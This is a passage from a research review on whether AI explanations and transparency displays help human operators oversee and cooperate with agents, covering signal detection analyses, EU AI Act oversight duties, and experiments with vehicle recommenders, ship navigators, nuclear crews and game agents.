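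The benefit of combining people with an AI system depended heavily on which was better alone. The combination outperformed both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the system alone when the system was better (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for several tasks, with an AI system that was right 73% of the time. On bird photographs, people alone scored 81% and the combination 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the combination 69%, which was worse than the system. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the system.

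On average, explanations from the system made no significant difference. But the experiments varied enormously, and an average over many kinds of explanation could hide some that help and others that do harm. Still, the result puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a new explanation helps.

The better partner alone is also not always the right comparison. As Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge, a hospital or a court may have to keep a person in charge, and a person may be worth having if they prevent a few very serious errors. In the invented case, the operator who accepts 10 wrong recommendations is no more accurate than the agent alone, but loses 115 points instead of 250.

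Berger and colleagues suggest having the person and the AI system decide independently, with a second person breaking the tie if they disagree. This beat giving people advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall, and it beat advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons. But it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, which would be hard to arrange at a console where one person is already watching four robots.

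### When the agent keeps acting

Nearly all of this evidence is about single cases, in which a person reads a review, receives advice, decides, and moves on to an unrelated review. Several things change when an agent acts over time.

An agent's mistakes can build on one another. Suppose a coding agent takes 20 steps, each step has a 5% chance of being wrong, and any wrong step that gets through ruins the work. With no supervision, the work succeeds 36% of the time. An operator who catches 40% of the wrong steps raises this to 54%, and one who catches 60% raises it to 67%. Rejecting a good step usually only delays the work, so correct rejections matter more here than in a set of separate cases. This calculation underestimates the success of agents that notice and repair their own mistakes, but experiments on single cases don't measure either the repairs or the way mistakes build up.

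The agent may act without asking for a decision. Applying signal detection theory requires a set of recommendations that can be counted as right or wrong, but Robot 3 keeps driving without making any, and the operator has to notice that there is something to decide. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* defines overreliance to include delegating decisions that a person should not have delegated. An operator who never looks at Robot 3 has accepted everything it does, even though they don't appear to have accepted any advice.

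The right decision is also not always clear. A beer review has a known label, but if the operator overrides a halt and the robot gets through safely, the halt could still have been sensible given the gas reading. Timing matters too, because sending Robot 3 in after ten minutes may be the correct decision but too late to be useful.

The comparisons are also harder to make with a working robot. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people made their own judgement before they saw the advice, so the researchers could tell what the advice had changed. But an operator often learns about a decision only after the robot has begun to act on it. There may also be no score for a person working alone, because one person can't search four buildings alone. Vaccaro and colleagues had to leave out tasks that one partner couldn't do without the other.

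Reliance changes as people gain experience with a system, but Raees and Papangelis found little research on how it develops. Operators could find an explanation helpful in the first hour and ignore it by the third.

A fair test of an agent's explanations should compare them with a simple confidence figure, since the figure alone may be enough to help the operator.

### Measures for agents that act over time

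Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, propose measures that suit such agents better. They illustrate them with a small computer game in which a soldier protects farmers from skeletons. The soldier is an agent that has learned by trial and error, and people receive explanations of its behaviour. Researchers could then test whether people can do the following:

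- *Predict the next action.* This is easy to check, but people may guess it, and one action means little if the agent takes thousands.
- *Identify the overall goal.* People choose from a list, such as protecting the villager or only killing skeletons. The researchers need to train a separate agent for each goal.
- *Predict the next sub-goal*, such as crossing the nearest bridge. This suits long tasks, but nobody has an agreed way to establish what an agent's sub-goal really is.
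- *Say what would change the agent's behaviour*, for instance moving the villager closer to the soldier.

For people who work alongside agents, Gyevnar and Towers suggest measuring how well the team completes the task, how often its members get in each other's way, and how long the task takes. Task scores are generally easy to measure, but a team may do well without using the explanations, so they recommend a comparison group that gets none. In some studies, that group could instead be told only the agent's next action. This comparison would be useful for Robot 3 because it would show whether explaining why it is going to the rear door helps more than just saying that it is going there.

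When people are tested on how well they can predict an agent's next action, the explanation they get can't state that action. But the next action, such as "rear door in 3 minutes", may be what an operator most needs to know. An explanation designed to do well on the test could therefore be less useful during actual work.

Gyevnar and Towers also want researchers to measure "actionability", which they define as an explanation's ability to affect or change human behaviour. This measure is too generous on its own, because it would count the highlights that led people to accept wrong answers about beer reviews. Researchers also need to record whether each change was for the better.

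*Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) would supply such a record for recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. It also separates sensitivity from bias, but with measures of each that don't depend on bell curves. To apply it to agents, someone would still have to decide which of an agent's actions were right.

### What European law asks of the overseer

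Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it for problems, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much.

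The duty has not yet taken effect. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the EU has moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules.

The article describes what overseers must be able to do, but sets no hit rate or correct rejection rate. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) counts oversight as effective if it reliably reduces the risks of using a system. It analyses oversight as a signal detection task in which the overseer has to pick out inaccurate or unfair outputs. By that standard, the explanations in the invented case would have contributed nothing, since just as many wrong recommendations got through.

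Checking this in practice would take a lot of work. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum describe a choice between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and experiments with overseers in many different settings, which take a lot of resources. A checklist could confirm that Robot 3 has a stop button and a panel for explanations. To find out whether operators use them at the right moments, testers would have to run missions in which some of the halts are mistakes.

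## Experiments with operators of unmanned vehicles, ships and power plants

For about ten years, human-factors researchers have tested whether people use an agent's advice better when its display shows more of its reasoning. In most of the tests, a mission appears on a map, and software recommends one unmanned vehicle for it (Plan A) and offers another as an alternative (Plan B). The operator accepts Plan A or switches to Plan B before time runs out. The researchers choose beforehand which missions will come with wrong advice, so they can count hits and correct rejections exactly. They vary how much the display shows, usually with the SAT levels as a guide.

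Each mission is a separate case, so the task leaves out much of what makes the rescue operator's work hard. But it keeps the two kinds of mistake separate, and each person makes far more decisions than they could in a real mission.

### The first Army experiments

Mercado and colleagues (2016) and Stowers and colleagues (2020), both teams that included Chen, showed people managing unmanned vehicles different amounts of an agent's reasoning. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, cite both studies as evidence that people use advice more accurately when they see more of the reasoning, without slower decisions or a higher workload. Trust and usability ratings also rose. Both teams also tested messages about uncertainty in the surroundings, such as a warning that fog's effect on a vehicle's speed was uncertain. Adding these messages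 to the reasoning could raise the hit rate further.

Other Army experiments were less encouraging. The display for the robotic mule did not change people's situation awareness, even though the SAT model is meant to support it. In the convoy study, giving the agent's reason made people less complacent about its advice, but also showing the age of the information undid much of that gain. An explanation could therefore help people check the advice or just give them more to look at.

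### Two hundred missions

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft tested this with 131 students, whose average age was 20. In a two-hour session, each student completed 200 missions of at most 25 seconds each, 100 with low transparency and 100 with high. The students received course credit and up to 30 Australian dollars for good performance. The software, called the Recommender, was right on 75% of missions. The students knew that it was only "reasonably reliable", and after every mission they learned whether it had been right.

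To choose well, a student had to compare two vehicles on three scores: the time to reach the search area, how easily others could discover the vehicle, and fuel use. Lower was better on all three. The scores' weights varied by mission, and map symbols marked hazards that would change a vehicle's score if they lay on its path.

Here is an invented mission of this kind, in which time counts for 80%. A ground vehicle needs 20 minutes and an aircraft needs 15, but a storm on the aircraft's path adds 14, so the aircraft really needs 29 minutes and the ground vehicle is the better choice. The Recommender can go wrong in two ways:

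- It adds only 10 minutes for the storm and calculates 25 for the aircraft. It still recommends the ground vehicle, so the error does no harm.
- It misses the storm altogether, calculates 15 minutes and recommends the aircraft. Now its advice is wrong.

The low-transparency display showed little more than how much weight the Recommender gave to each score. The high-transparency display also showed which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each score, with bar graphs of the calculation. The graphs showed, above each bar, a symbol for every hazard it had taken into account and the number it had added or subtracted. A student could therefore see if the Recommender had missed the storm, because the symbol would be absent, or had miscalculated, because the number would be wrong. Students could see the map and its hazards in both conditions, so they could always work out the answer by hand.

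The averages were as follows:

| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (hits) | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice refused (correct rejections) | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity, d' | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| Bias, c (negative = leans towards accepting) | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
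| Usability, from 0 to 100 | 57.6 | 61.1 |

Every difference was statistically significant except the one in correct rejections.

The hit rates in the table follow a published correction by Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2025), *Correction*. The original article's table of averages had swapped the rates, giving 91% for low transparency and 86% for high transparency, the reverse of the main result. The article's text, statistical tests and a second table had them right, so the conclusions stand.

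In every 100 missions, students with the fuller display accepted about four more of the 75 right recommendations. With either display, students accepted about seven of the 25 wrong ones. Given how much the students varied, the experiment would probably have detected a true change in correct rejections if it were much larger than five points.

This result is strange because the fuller display exposed every mistake the Recommender made. One reason may be that the graph doesn't show a missed hazard, so people have to compare the graph with the map to notice it. The display could also mislead, since the green outline that marked the better vehicle on each score sometimes surrounded the wrong one. Students who found an error also had to work out whether it mattered, because the researchers had put harmless errors into 10% of the missions with right advice to stop students from choosing Plan B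 whenever they saw something wrong.

### Is a bias to agree a fault?

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft warn designers that more transparency may lead people to rely too much on wrong advice. Whether the students relied on it too much depends on what each mistake costs. Under signal detection theory, the best bias for an operator is

c* = (1/d') × ln[(share of wrong advice × cost of accepting it) / (share of right advice × cost of refusing it)]

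where ln is the natural logarithm. A quarter of the advice was wrong. If both mistakes cost the same, the best bias at the higher sensitivity is ln(0.25/0.75)/2.15, or about −0.51. The students' bias was −0.39, so even with the fuller display they were slightly too reluctant to accept advice, and the shift from −0.25 had moved them in the right direction.

If accepting wrong advice is ten times as bad as refusing right advice, as it might be with people inside a damaged building, the best bias becomes about +0.56. The operator should then lean towards refusing, and the shift in the experiment was in the wrong direction. Bias is therefore not a fault in itself, and the experiment can't show whether people would have become more cautious if accepting wrong advice had had worse consequences for them.

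The change in the students' bias also offset part of their gain in sensitivity. The theory implies that if their bias had stayed at −0.25 while their sensitivity rose, they would have accepted about one fewer of every 25 wrong recommendations.

### Better than working alone?

The students first practised on 20 missions without advice and chose the right vehicle 83% of the time on average. With advice, their overall accuracy, calculated from the hit and correct rejection rates, was 82.5% at low transparency and 86.5% at high transparency. The Recommender alone would have been right 75% of the time.

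So the combination beat both partners only with the fuller display. Advice that came with little reasoning saved the students a couple of seconds but apparently didn't improve their choices. The comparison is rough, because 20 practice missions are few and the students were still learning. Their learning makes the low-transparency result look worse, since they should have improved with practice whatever the display showed. The 2024 study wasn't designed for this comparison, and later studies would benefit from a proper set of missions without advice.

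### Adding a confidence label

Of the 131 students, 67 also saw a confidence label on each piece of the Recommender's advice. They learned in training that "highly confident" meant 90% and "somewhat confident" meant 60%. The labels were accurate. In each block of 100 missions, the advice was right on 45 of the 50 labeled "highly confident" and on 30 of the 50 labeled "somewhat confident".

The labels made no overall difference to accuracy, speed, workload, trust or usability, but the students did use them. When advice was labelled "highly confident", they accepted 91% of right advice and refused 64% of wrong advice. When it was labelled "somewhat confident", they accepted 87% of right advice and refused 74% of wrong advice, and they took longer to decide. Their greater caution with less confident advice led them to refuse more wrong advice but also more right advice, and the two effects cancelled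 out over a whole block.

A confidence label can't do much more than this if the advice is usually right. Advice with a 60% chance of being right is still more likely to be right than its opposite, so the label alone never gives an operator a reason to reject it. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft contrast this with a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots decided how to deal with ice in flight. Low-confidence advice in that experiment was right on only 25% of trials, so a pilot could do well just by rejecting it every time, and some reported doing so. The confidence display helped those pilots avoid bad advice, but their strategy also rejects low-confidence advice that happens to be right.

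Reasons helped students more than a confidence figure did, unlike in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, where explanations added nothing to such a figure. Students with the fuller display and no label had an average sensitivity of 2.18, compared with 1.83 for those with the sparse display and a label. The most likely explanation is that students could check the Recommender's sums against the map, whereas highlighted words in a beer review give readers nothing to check.

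Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, report a similar contrast from two experiments on a simplified task of avoiding collisions between ships. In one, they told people beforehand which features of the situation the decision aid used, and these people followed the aid more often and did better as a result. In the other, they showed a confidence estimate beside each recommendation, which brought no benefit. A few sentences of training are about the easiest form of transparency to provide. But this training helped by making people follow the aid more, which would be a poor result if the aid were often wrong.

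### How often the advice is right

People have less reason to check a reliable agent, so they may miss its rare mistakes. With an unreliable agent, they may reject good advice. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, tested whether more transparency would correct both tendencies. They assigned 193 people to four groups. The Recommender was 65% reliable for two groups and 90% reliable for the other two. In each pair, one group saw a medium level of transparency and the other a high level. Everybody completed 120 missions, with up to a minute for each.

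The medium display showed the final scores and which vehicle was better on each score. The high display also showed how the Recommender had arrived at those scores. Participants had to choose a plan and say whether the Recommender's information was accurate. A response counted as a hit only if both answers were right, so that participants would not get credit for accepting good advice without understanding it.

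The high display raised the hit rate from 88% to 94%, cut the time for a correct decision from 18 seconds to 13.5, and reduced workload. Most of its effect on hits came from people with the less reliable Recommender, who had fewer hits than people with the reliable one when using the medium display but not when using the high display. When an agent is often wrong, showing how it reached its conclusions seems to stop people from giving up on it altogether.

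Some of the gain may come from the strict definition of a hit, which gave no credit to a participant with the medium display who picked the right vehicle but missed a harmless error. The high display showed the symbols and numbers that would reveal such errors, so part of the improvement could be in spotting them rather than in choosing vehicles.

Transparency had no overall effect on how often people correctly rejected wrong advice. With the fuller display, people refused 76% of the wrong advice from the 65%-reliable Recommender, but only 65% of it from the 90%-reliable one. With the medium display, they refused 67% of the more reliable version's wrong advice. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that transparency keeps people from rejecting good advice when the agent is often wrong, but doesn't keep them from accepting bad advice when the agent is usually right, possibly because they check a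 reliable agent less.

That is probably right, though the evidence for the second half is weak. The more reliable Recommender gave inaccurate information on only 12 of its 120 missions, and some of those errors were harmless. An 11-point gap therefore amounts to about one wrong recommendation per person. The interaction between reliability and transparency was also not significant for correct rejections. Any experiment on very reliable agents will have this difficulty, because they make few mistakes for people to catch.

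### Reading the reasons in place of checking

An explanation could also make people check less. Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) measured checking directly in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*. Participants could verify the decision aid's advice with a calculator, but paid a financial penalty each time. The study also varied the amount of money at stake in a decision.

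When the stakes were high, people checked more, refused more wrong advice and reported a higher workload. People who saw more of the aid's reasoning were no more accurate, but they checked less and high stakes no longer slowed them down. Loft and colleagues count both effects as benefits, since checking takes time and money. They may well be right in this experiment, but less checking is more worrying for a supervisor, because the calculator was the only source of information that didn't depend on the aid. If Robot 3's display describes the hole in the ground in such detail that the operator no longer looks at the second camera, the few seconds saved come at the expense of the operator's best chance of spotting the shadow.

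Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft report worse results from a 2021 study of unmanned vehicles by Bhaskara and colleagues, in which more transparency made people more inclined to agree with advice, less likely to reject wrong advice and less able to tell right advice from wrong.

Several later studies looked for conditions under which people would use the detail to catch mistakes. None of the obvious candidates worked.

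In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* (2024), Tatasciore and Loft gave people either 25 or 12 seconds to choose a vehicle. People with less time used the advice less accurately, and the fuller display did not prevent this. According to *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, the same holds when people have other tasks to do at the same time. Both findings matter for an operator with four robots, who is short of time and always has other tasks.

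Telling people to be careful doesn't seem to help, either. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), the software told some participants to take their time and check the display whenever their trust in it was inappropriate. Their accuracy didn't improve, and they didn't benefit more from the fuller display than others did. The fuller display again improved accuracy, speed, workload and trust. A general reminder to check doesn't tell people what to look for.

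The operator may matter as much as the display. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) links the benefit of transparency to attention control, the ability to stay focused on what matters and ignore the rest. In data unpublished at the time, Tatasciore and colleagues found that the fuller display improved accuracy more for people with better attention control. If that holds up, an average gain in the other studies may combine a substantial improvement for some people with a much smaller one for others, and a company might get more from choosing and training its operators than from redesigning its screens.

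A more radical option, which might be better, is to show people the analysis and let them draw the conclusion. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* that nearly all earlier studies had combined extra information with a recommendation, which may encourage people to defer to the software. Their experiment varied the two separately, with three amounts of information and with or without recommendations. An operator could use a display that shows only the analysis to plan a mission. It would be less useful with Robot 3, because the robot's halt already amounts to a recommendation.

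### Navigators and reactor crews

Students who learned a task an hour ago may read a display differently from people who do the job for a living. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft acknowledge this, but note that studies of experts in other fields have mostly found benefits too.

*Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, a thesis based on five articles by van de Merwe and colleagues, examines ships that steer themselves while a person supervises. The researchers first observed and interviewed 11 navigators at work to find out what they need to know when ships meet. They then developed a display in workshops with five navigators and tested it on 34 in realistic traffic, with different layers of information about why the system planned to turn. The results, published in 2024, showed that the amount of information displayed affected the navigators' situation awareness and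 task performance, but not their mental workload. The thesis concludes that supervisors need insight into a system's reasoning.

The mule's display had left situation awareness unchanged. The results may differ because the navigators' display was based on a study of their own work, so it answered questions they already had. They also knew the rules for avoiding collisions, so they would have learned a lot from a short reason such as "the other ship must give way", which a student would need explained.

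Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft nevertheless warn, based on the navigation study, that designers should be careful about adding information when decisions are urgent. A navigator who needs another half-minute to read the reasons may run out of room to manoeuvre.

The most important result for agents comes from nuclear power. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed operating crews in a full-scope simulator of a power plant. The first two made the plant's small automatic devices more visible, including controllers, protection systems and interlocks, which block an action until some condition holds. An interlock might keep a pump from starting while a valve is closed. If the display doesn't show this, the crew sees only a pump that won't start. Both experiments appeared to confirm that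 crews perform better when they can see what such devices are doing.

In the third experiment, the software carried out whole procedures by itself, and separate agent displays showed what it was doing. The researchers couldn't reproduce the benefit, and they advise caution in extending the principle from components to agents.

The third experiment may have found no benefit because its agent executed a procedure. A crew that knows an interlock is blocking the pump can open the valve and carry on. When an agent executes a procedure, the crew has to follow a sequence of steps and judge whether to interrupt it, and knowing the current step isn't enough to decide that. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft note that a new system can also change who does what in a control room, with unexpected effects. But the third experiment also changed the display. Crews may find information about an agent easier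 to ignore on a separate screen than beside the pump it concerns, so the result could reflect poor placement. Professional crews are also hard to recruit in large numbers, and failing to find a benefit with them doesn't prove there was none.

Even so, Robot 3 is much more like the procedure software than like an interlock. It is sobering that the benefit disappeared when the machine began to act on its own.

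In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, a 2023 laboratory experiment, people had to recognise hostile behaviour in a situation that kept changing as they watched, unlike the map in the standard vehicle task. An automated aid improved their results, but they still did worse with it than the aid would have done alone. Transparency made no significant difference to any measure of performance. When the researchers suddenly removed the aid, people showed little sign of having learned the task from it. The study suggests that explanations may be less useful when the situation changes while people are reading them, especially if the task already demands a lot of thought.

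### Why the reviews disagree

The thesis on navigation includes a review of 17 experiments. People responded to an agent's proposals in some, supervised an agent in others, and only watched in the rest. The overall trend favoured transparency. When people responded to proposals or supervised, it tended to improve situation awareness and performance without adding workload, although results varied with the task and the type of agent. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft also cite a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens among the work that associates transparency with more accurate decisions and no added time or effort. However, Rajabiyazdi analysed ten studies and could not conclude that transparency helps on average.

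In the newest synthesis, from 2025, Tatasciore and colleagues pooled only six experiments, all their own and all with the vehicle task, including the two in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*. Besides the average benefits already mentioned, the fuller display made people more inclined to agree with the advice. It did not increase correct rejections of bad advice, so the gain in sensitivity came from accepting more good advice. The agreement between experiments is reassuring, but they all used the same task and laboratory, and the participants were mostly students.

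The pool also seems to leave out the least favourable evidence. All four earlier experiments in it showed better sensitivity with more transparency, so it can't include the 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, which found poorer sensitivity, and presumably doesn't include the one by Loft and colleagues, which found no gain in accuracy. Loft co-authored both. Those experiments used similar tasks but not quite the same one, which could be a good reason to exclude them. Still, a reader who takes the pooled result as an average over all vehicle studies will be too optimistic.

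Some of the disagreement is arithmetic. Let r be the share of advice that is right. If more transparency changes the hit rate by ΔH and the correct rejection rate by ΔC, overall accuracy changes by

r × ΔH + (1 − r) × ΔC

A display's effect on overall accuracy depends on how often the agent is right. In an invented example, a display makes people accept 5 percentage points more of the right advice and reject 10 points less of the wrong advice. With an agent that is right 90% of the time, accuracy rises by 3.5 points. At 75% it rises by 1.25, and at 60% it falls by 1. Three researchers could therefore report that the same display helps, does almost nothing or does harm, even though it affects people in the same way each time. A review that averages overall accuracy across studies will partly reflect how reliable the agents in those studies were.

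The word "high" also means different things in different experiments, and so does the display it is compared with:

| Vehicle experiment | Advice or information right | Simpler display | Fuller display added | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gegoff and colleagues, 2023 (193 people) | 65% or 90% | Weights, better vehicle and final scores | How it calculated the scores | 88% → 94% | No clear change |
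| Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024 (131) | 75% | Weights | Better vehicle on each score and how it calculated them | 86% → 91% | 72% → 73% |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025, first experiment (73) | 80% | Weights | The same | 88% → 92% | No clear change |
| Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025, second experiment (88) | 80% | Weights | The same | Higher | No clear change |

Gegoff and colleagues left out the sparsest display because it had done badly so often before. A study that uses that display as its baseline is more likely to find a benefit, but the benefit may come more from replacing a bad display than from the explanation itself. The form of the explanation also matters. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that their participants decided faster because the display used icons and graphs, whereas earlier studies had mostly used text, which takes time to read.

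The experiments also differed in how people practised with the displays. In the first of the 2025 experiments, sparse and full displays alternated at random, and people could study each mission for six seconds before any advice appeared. The fuller display raised hits but not sensitivity. In the second experiment, each display had its own block of 50 missions. In the first block, people using the fuller display did no better than people using the sparse one. In the last block, those using the fuller display had more hits and better sensitivity. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that people need steady practice to work out how to use the extra information. If so, short experiments will tend to miss a benefit that an operator might get in the second week on the job. They would also miss cases where the operator has stopped reading the display by then.

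Reviews also combine outcomes that measure different things. The vehicle experiments repeatedly show that a display can raise trust and hits without helping anyone catch an error. Averaging them with the nuclear experiments also mixes different tasks, since the students answered a question about each piece of advice while the crews in the third experiment had to follow an agent that was already acting. A more useful synthesis would report correct rejections separately and keep studies of agents that advise apart from studies of agents that act. There are now many studies of agents that advise but very few of agents that act, and those few don't yet show a reliable benefit.

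## Experiments with people who share a task with robots and game agents

An operator who takes over Robot 1 to lift one end of a beam has to work with Robot 2, which must lift the other end at the same moment. Gyevnar and Towers call this cooperation and distinguish it from oversight, in which the person only observes or instructs the agents. An operator steering one robot has to look away from the work to read about another, so an explanation helps only if it saves the team more time than it takes to read.

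Researchers mostly study cooperation with video games, because both partners can act freely and the score is easy to record.

### A house in Minecraft

Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, ran two experiments in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build with them. A person and an agent had to put up a four-level house from 89 pieces. Only the person could build. The agent collected materials and made some of the parts, and the two exchanged them through a shared chest. The person couldn't talk to the agent but could always see the agent's view of the game in a corner of the screen.

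The agent ran on two small decision trees, which are charts of questions that lead to a conclusion. It used one tree to guess what the person was doing and the other to choose its next action based on that guess. The researchers compared three displays: no explanation, a status line with the trees' current conclusions, and the trees themselves with the active branch highlighted.

In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each display. Every two minutes the researchers interrupted them with a quiz on their situation awareness:

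| Questions about | Status line, compared with no explanation | Decision trees, compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| What is happening now | No clear change | No clear change |
| How the agent makes its decisions | Better | Better |
| What the agent will do next | No clear change | Better |

The first row is unsurprising, since people could already see what the agent was doing. On this evidence, the trees were the better display.

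In the second experiment, 30 people built the house themselves, first alone and then with the agent, once with each display. All had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours. Their times for building alone fell into two clusters, so the researchers called the faster 17 people experts and the slower 13 novices. Novices finished faster with the status line than with no explanation, but not with the trees. Experts were slower with explanations than without them, and slower still when the display included the agent's guess about what they were doing.

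So the display that taught observers the most didn't help anyone build faster. Paleja and colleagues suggest that the experts could already predict the agent well enough, and that reading the explanations took them more time than it saved. That seems likely, because the researchers had tuned the agent to be cooperative. Experts might have gained more from explanations of an agent that often made mistakes.

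The researchers used the study's own data to split participants into experts and novices, so a larger study needs to confirm the difference between the two groups. People also rated the agent as more intelligent and a better partner when they could see its trees. The researchers had told them they would play with three different agents, but it was the same agent every time.

### Short messages in a fast game

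Shorter messages might work better if trees take too long to read during play. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) tested them in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen and deliver as many soups as they can. The agent chose among 12 subtasks, such as putting an onion in the pot, and sent messages stating its current choice. It sent a message only when the message was likely to matter, such as when the person was in its way, and waited at least six seconds between messages.

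Thirty-eight people played four 80-second sessions with written messages, spoken messages or none. Those who got messages averaged 114 points and those who got none averaged 125, a difference that was not statistically significant. Scores rose by 9.3 points per session with messages and 4.6 without, but that difference was not significant either. Fernandes and Sardinha take the faster rise as a hint that explanations help people adapt to an agent.

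However, the group with messages may have improved faster mainly because it started further behind, perhaps because the messages were distracting at first. Straight lines with these averages and slopes start at about 100 points with messages and 118 without, and end at about 128 and 132. The study was too small to detect anything but large effects, so it can't confirm or rule out this interpretation.

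The messages could also go out of date a moment after they appeared, because the agent reconsidered its subtask ten times a second. One participant told Fernandes and Sardinha that the agent had repeatedly announced one action and then done another. People who heard the messages rated their bond with the agent at 3.2 out of 7, compared with 4.3 for people who read them and 4.7 for people who got none. Some of those who read them hadn't noticed the messages until late in the experiment.

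Fernandes and Sardinha think that people treat a spoken intention as a promise. The computer voices varied in quality, which could also have lowered the ratings. Either way, an accurate report of what the agent currently intends is a poor basis for coordination if the agent doesn't stick to it. The message "Going to the rear door" helps the operator only if Robot 3 keeps going there long enough for the operator to plan around it.

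An agent can also tell people what it has inferred about them. In *Gap the (Theory of) Mind*, Amitai, Mirsky and Amir (2025) had people walk to one of four work stations while an agent tried to infer which one and bring the right tool. Some people could always see which stations the agent still considered possible, some could check by pressing a button, and some never saw this. Across the 279 people in the analysis, the three groups took almost exactly the same number of steps and amount of time.

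People could probably learn much of what the display showed by watching the agent move. Whenever the person stepped away from a station, the agent multiplied that station's probability by 0.05, then rescaled all the probabilities to add up to 1. It set off once a station's probability passed 0.95. If two stations were equally likely and the others had negligible probabilities, one step away from the first raised the second to 1/1.05, or about 0.952. The agent then started moving, and the person could see which station it had identified.

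According to the paper's subtitle, sharing these beliefs improved how people perceived the collaboration. But their satisfaction ratings didn't differ significantly, and the claim is based on written comments that ChatGPT sorted into themes and one of the researchers checked.

Predictions of the agent's next moves look more promising. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) describes an Overcooked experiment in which a separate program predicted these moves and displayed its predictions during play. According to Fernandes and Sardinha, such predictions can improve coordination even when the agent can't be interpreted. One group saw random predictions, which is a good way to check that any benefit comes from the content and not just from having something extra on the screen.

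### Agreeing on a plan before the first move

Partners can also decide who does what before they start. Pandya, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Strategy Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration*, invited people to a laboratory to play two computer games with simulated robots. In the first, a person and a robot each had to collect a treasure from a maze. The treasures were behind doors that opened only while someone stood on a button, so one partner had to hold a door open for the other. Several strategies for dividing the work were good, but only if both partners followed the same one.

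To explain a strategy, a program grouped recorded games by strategy and looked for landmarks, the situations that occurred in every game in a group. One landmark could be the person standing on the upper button while the robot has the upper treasure. ChatGPT then wrote a short sentence about what happened between each landmark and the next.

Participants saw landmark images with these sentences, a video that paused for ten seconds at each landmark to show the text, a plain video, or no explanation. The researchers recruited 49 people but analysed only 43 because of technical errors. In the maze, the four groups had 14, 11, 10 and 8 members.

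In the first maze game, right after the explanation, both landmark groups finished significantly faster than the group with no explanation, but the plain-video group did not. The type of explanation accounted for about a quarter of the variation in finishing times. In the second game, where people had to cross an open space without hitting two robots, all three kinds of explanation made the first attempt faster.

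In the maze experiment, the significant differences in time were between the landmark groups and the group with no explanation, which doesn't prove that landmarks are better than video. The landmark groups also had text to read, and that text may explain much of the difference.

The robot guided the explanation groups through the remaining strategies. Then everyone played with a new robot that picked a strategy at random and didn't announce it. The groups' finishing times no longer differed significantly in either game. Pandya and colleagues note that everyone had practised the same maze four times by then. People without explanations had mostly repeated the first strategy they found, but this didn't measurably slow them down with the new robot. The explanations seem to have saved people some practice without preparing them better for a silent robot, although the study could have missed a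 moderate benefit because the groups were so small.

*Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) found a similar head start in a study of 60 people. Each person flew a simulated surveillance aircraft and could give orders to a second one flown by an agent. They had to identify targets and the targets' weapons, which meant flying close enough to risk damage. Before the four missions, one group read a six-page document about the agent, one had a practice round with it, and one did neither.

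The average scores were 1,287, 1,295 and 1,275 points, so preparation made almost no difference to them, but it did change how people played. The agent's aircraft could withstand more damage, so it made sense to send it after the weapons. In the first two missions, both prepared groups did this more often than the unprepared group, which later moved towards the same strategy.

Many people who had read the document took the idea too far and gave the agent all the dangerous work. This reliably earned about 1,300 points, 600 for the targets and 700 for an undamaged aircraft. But the agent couldn't identify every weapon alone in the time available, so these people missed the bonus for finishing early. The best players earned that bonus by taking some of the risk themselves. An explanation that quickly gets a team to a decent strategy can also stop the team from looking for a better one.

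### Learning where an agent fails

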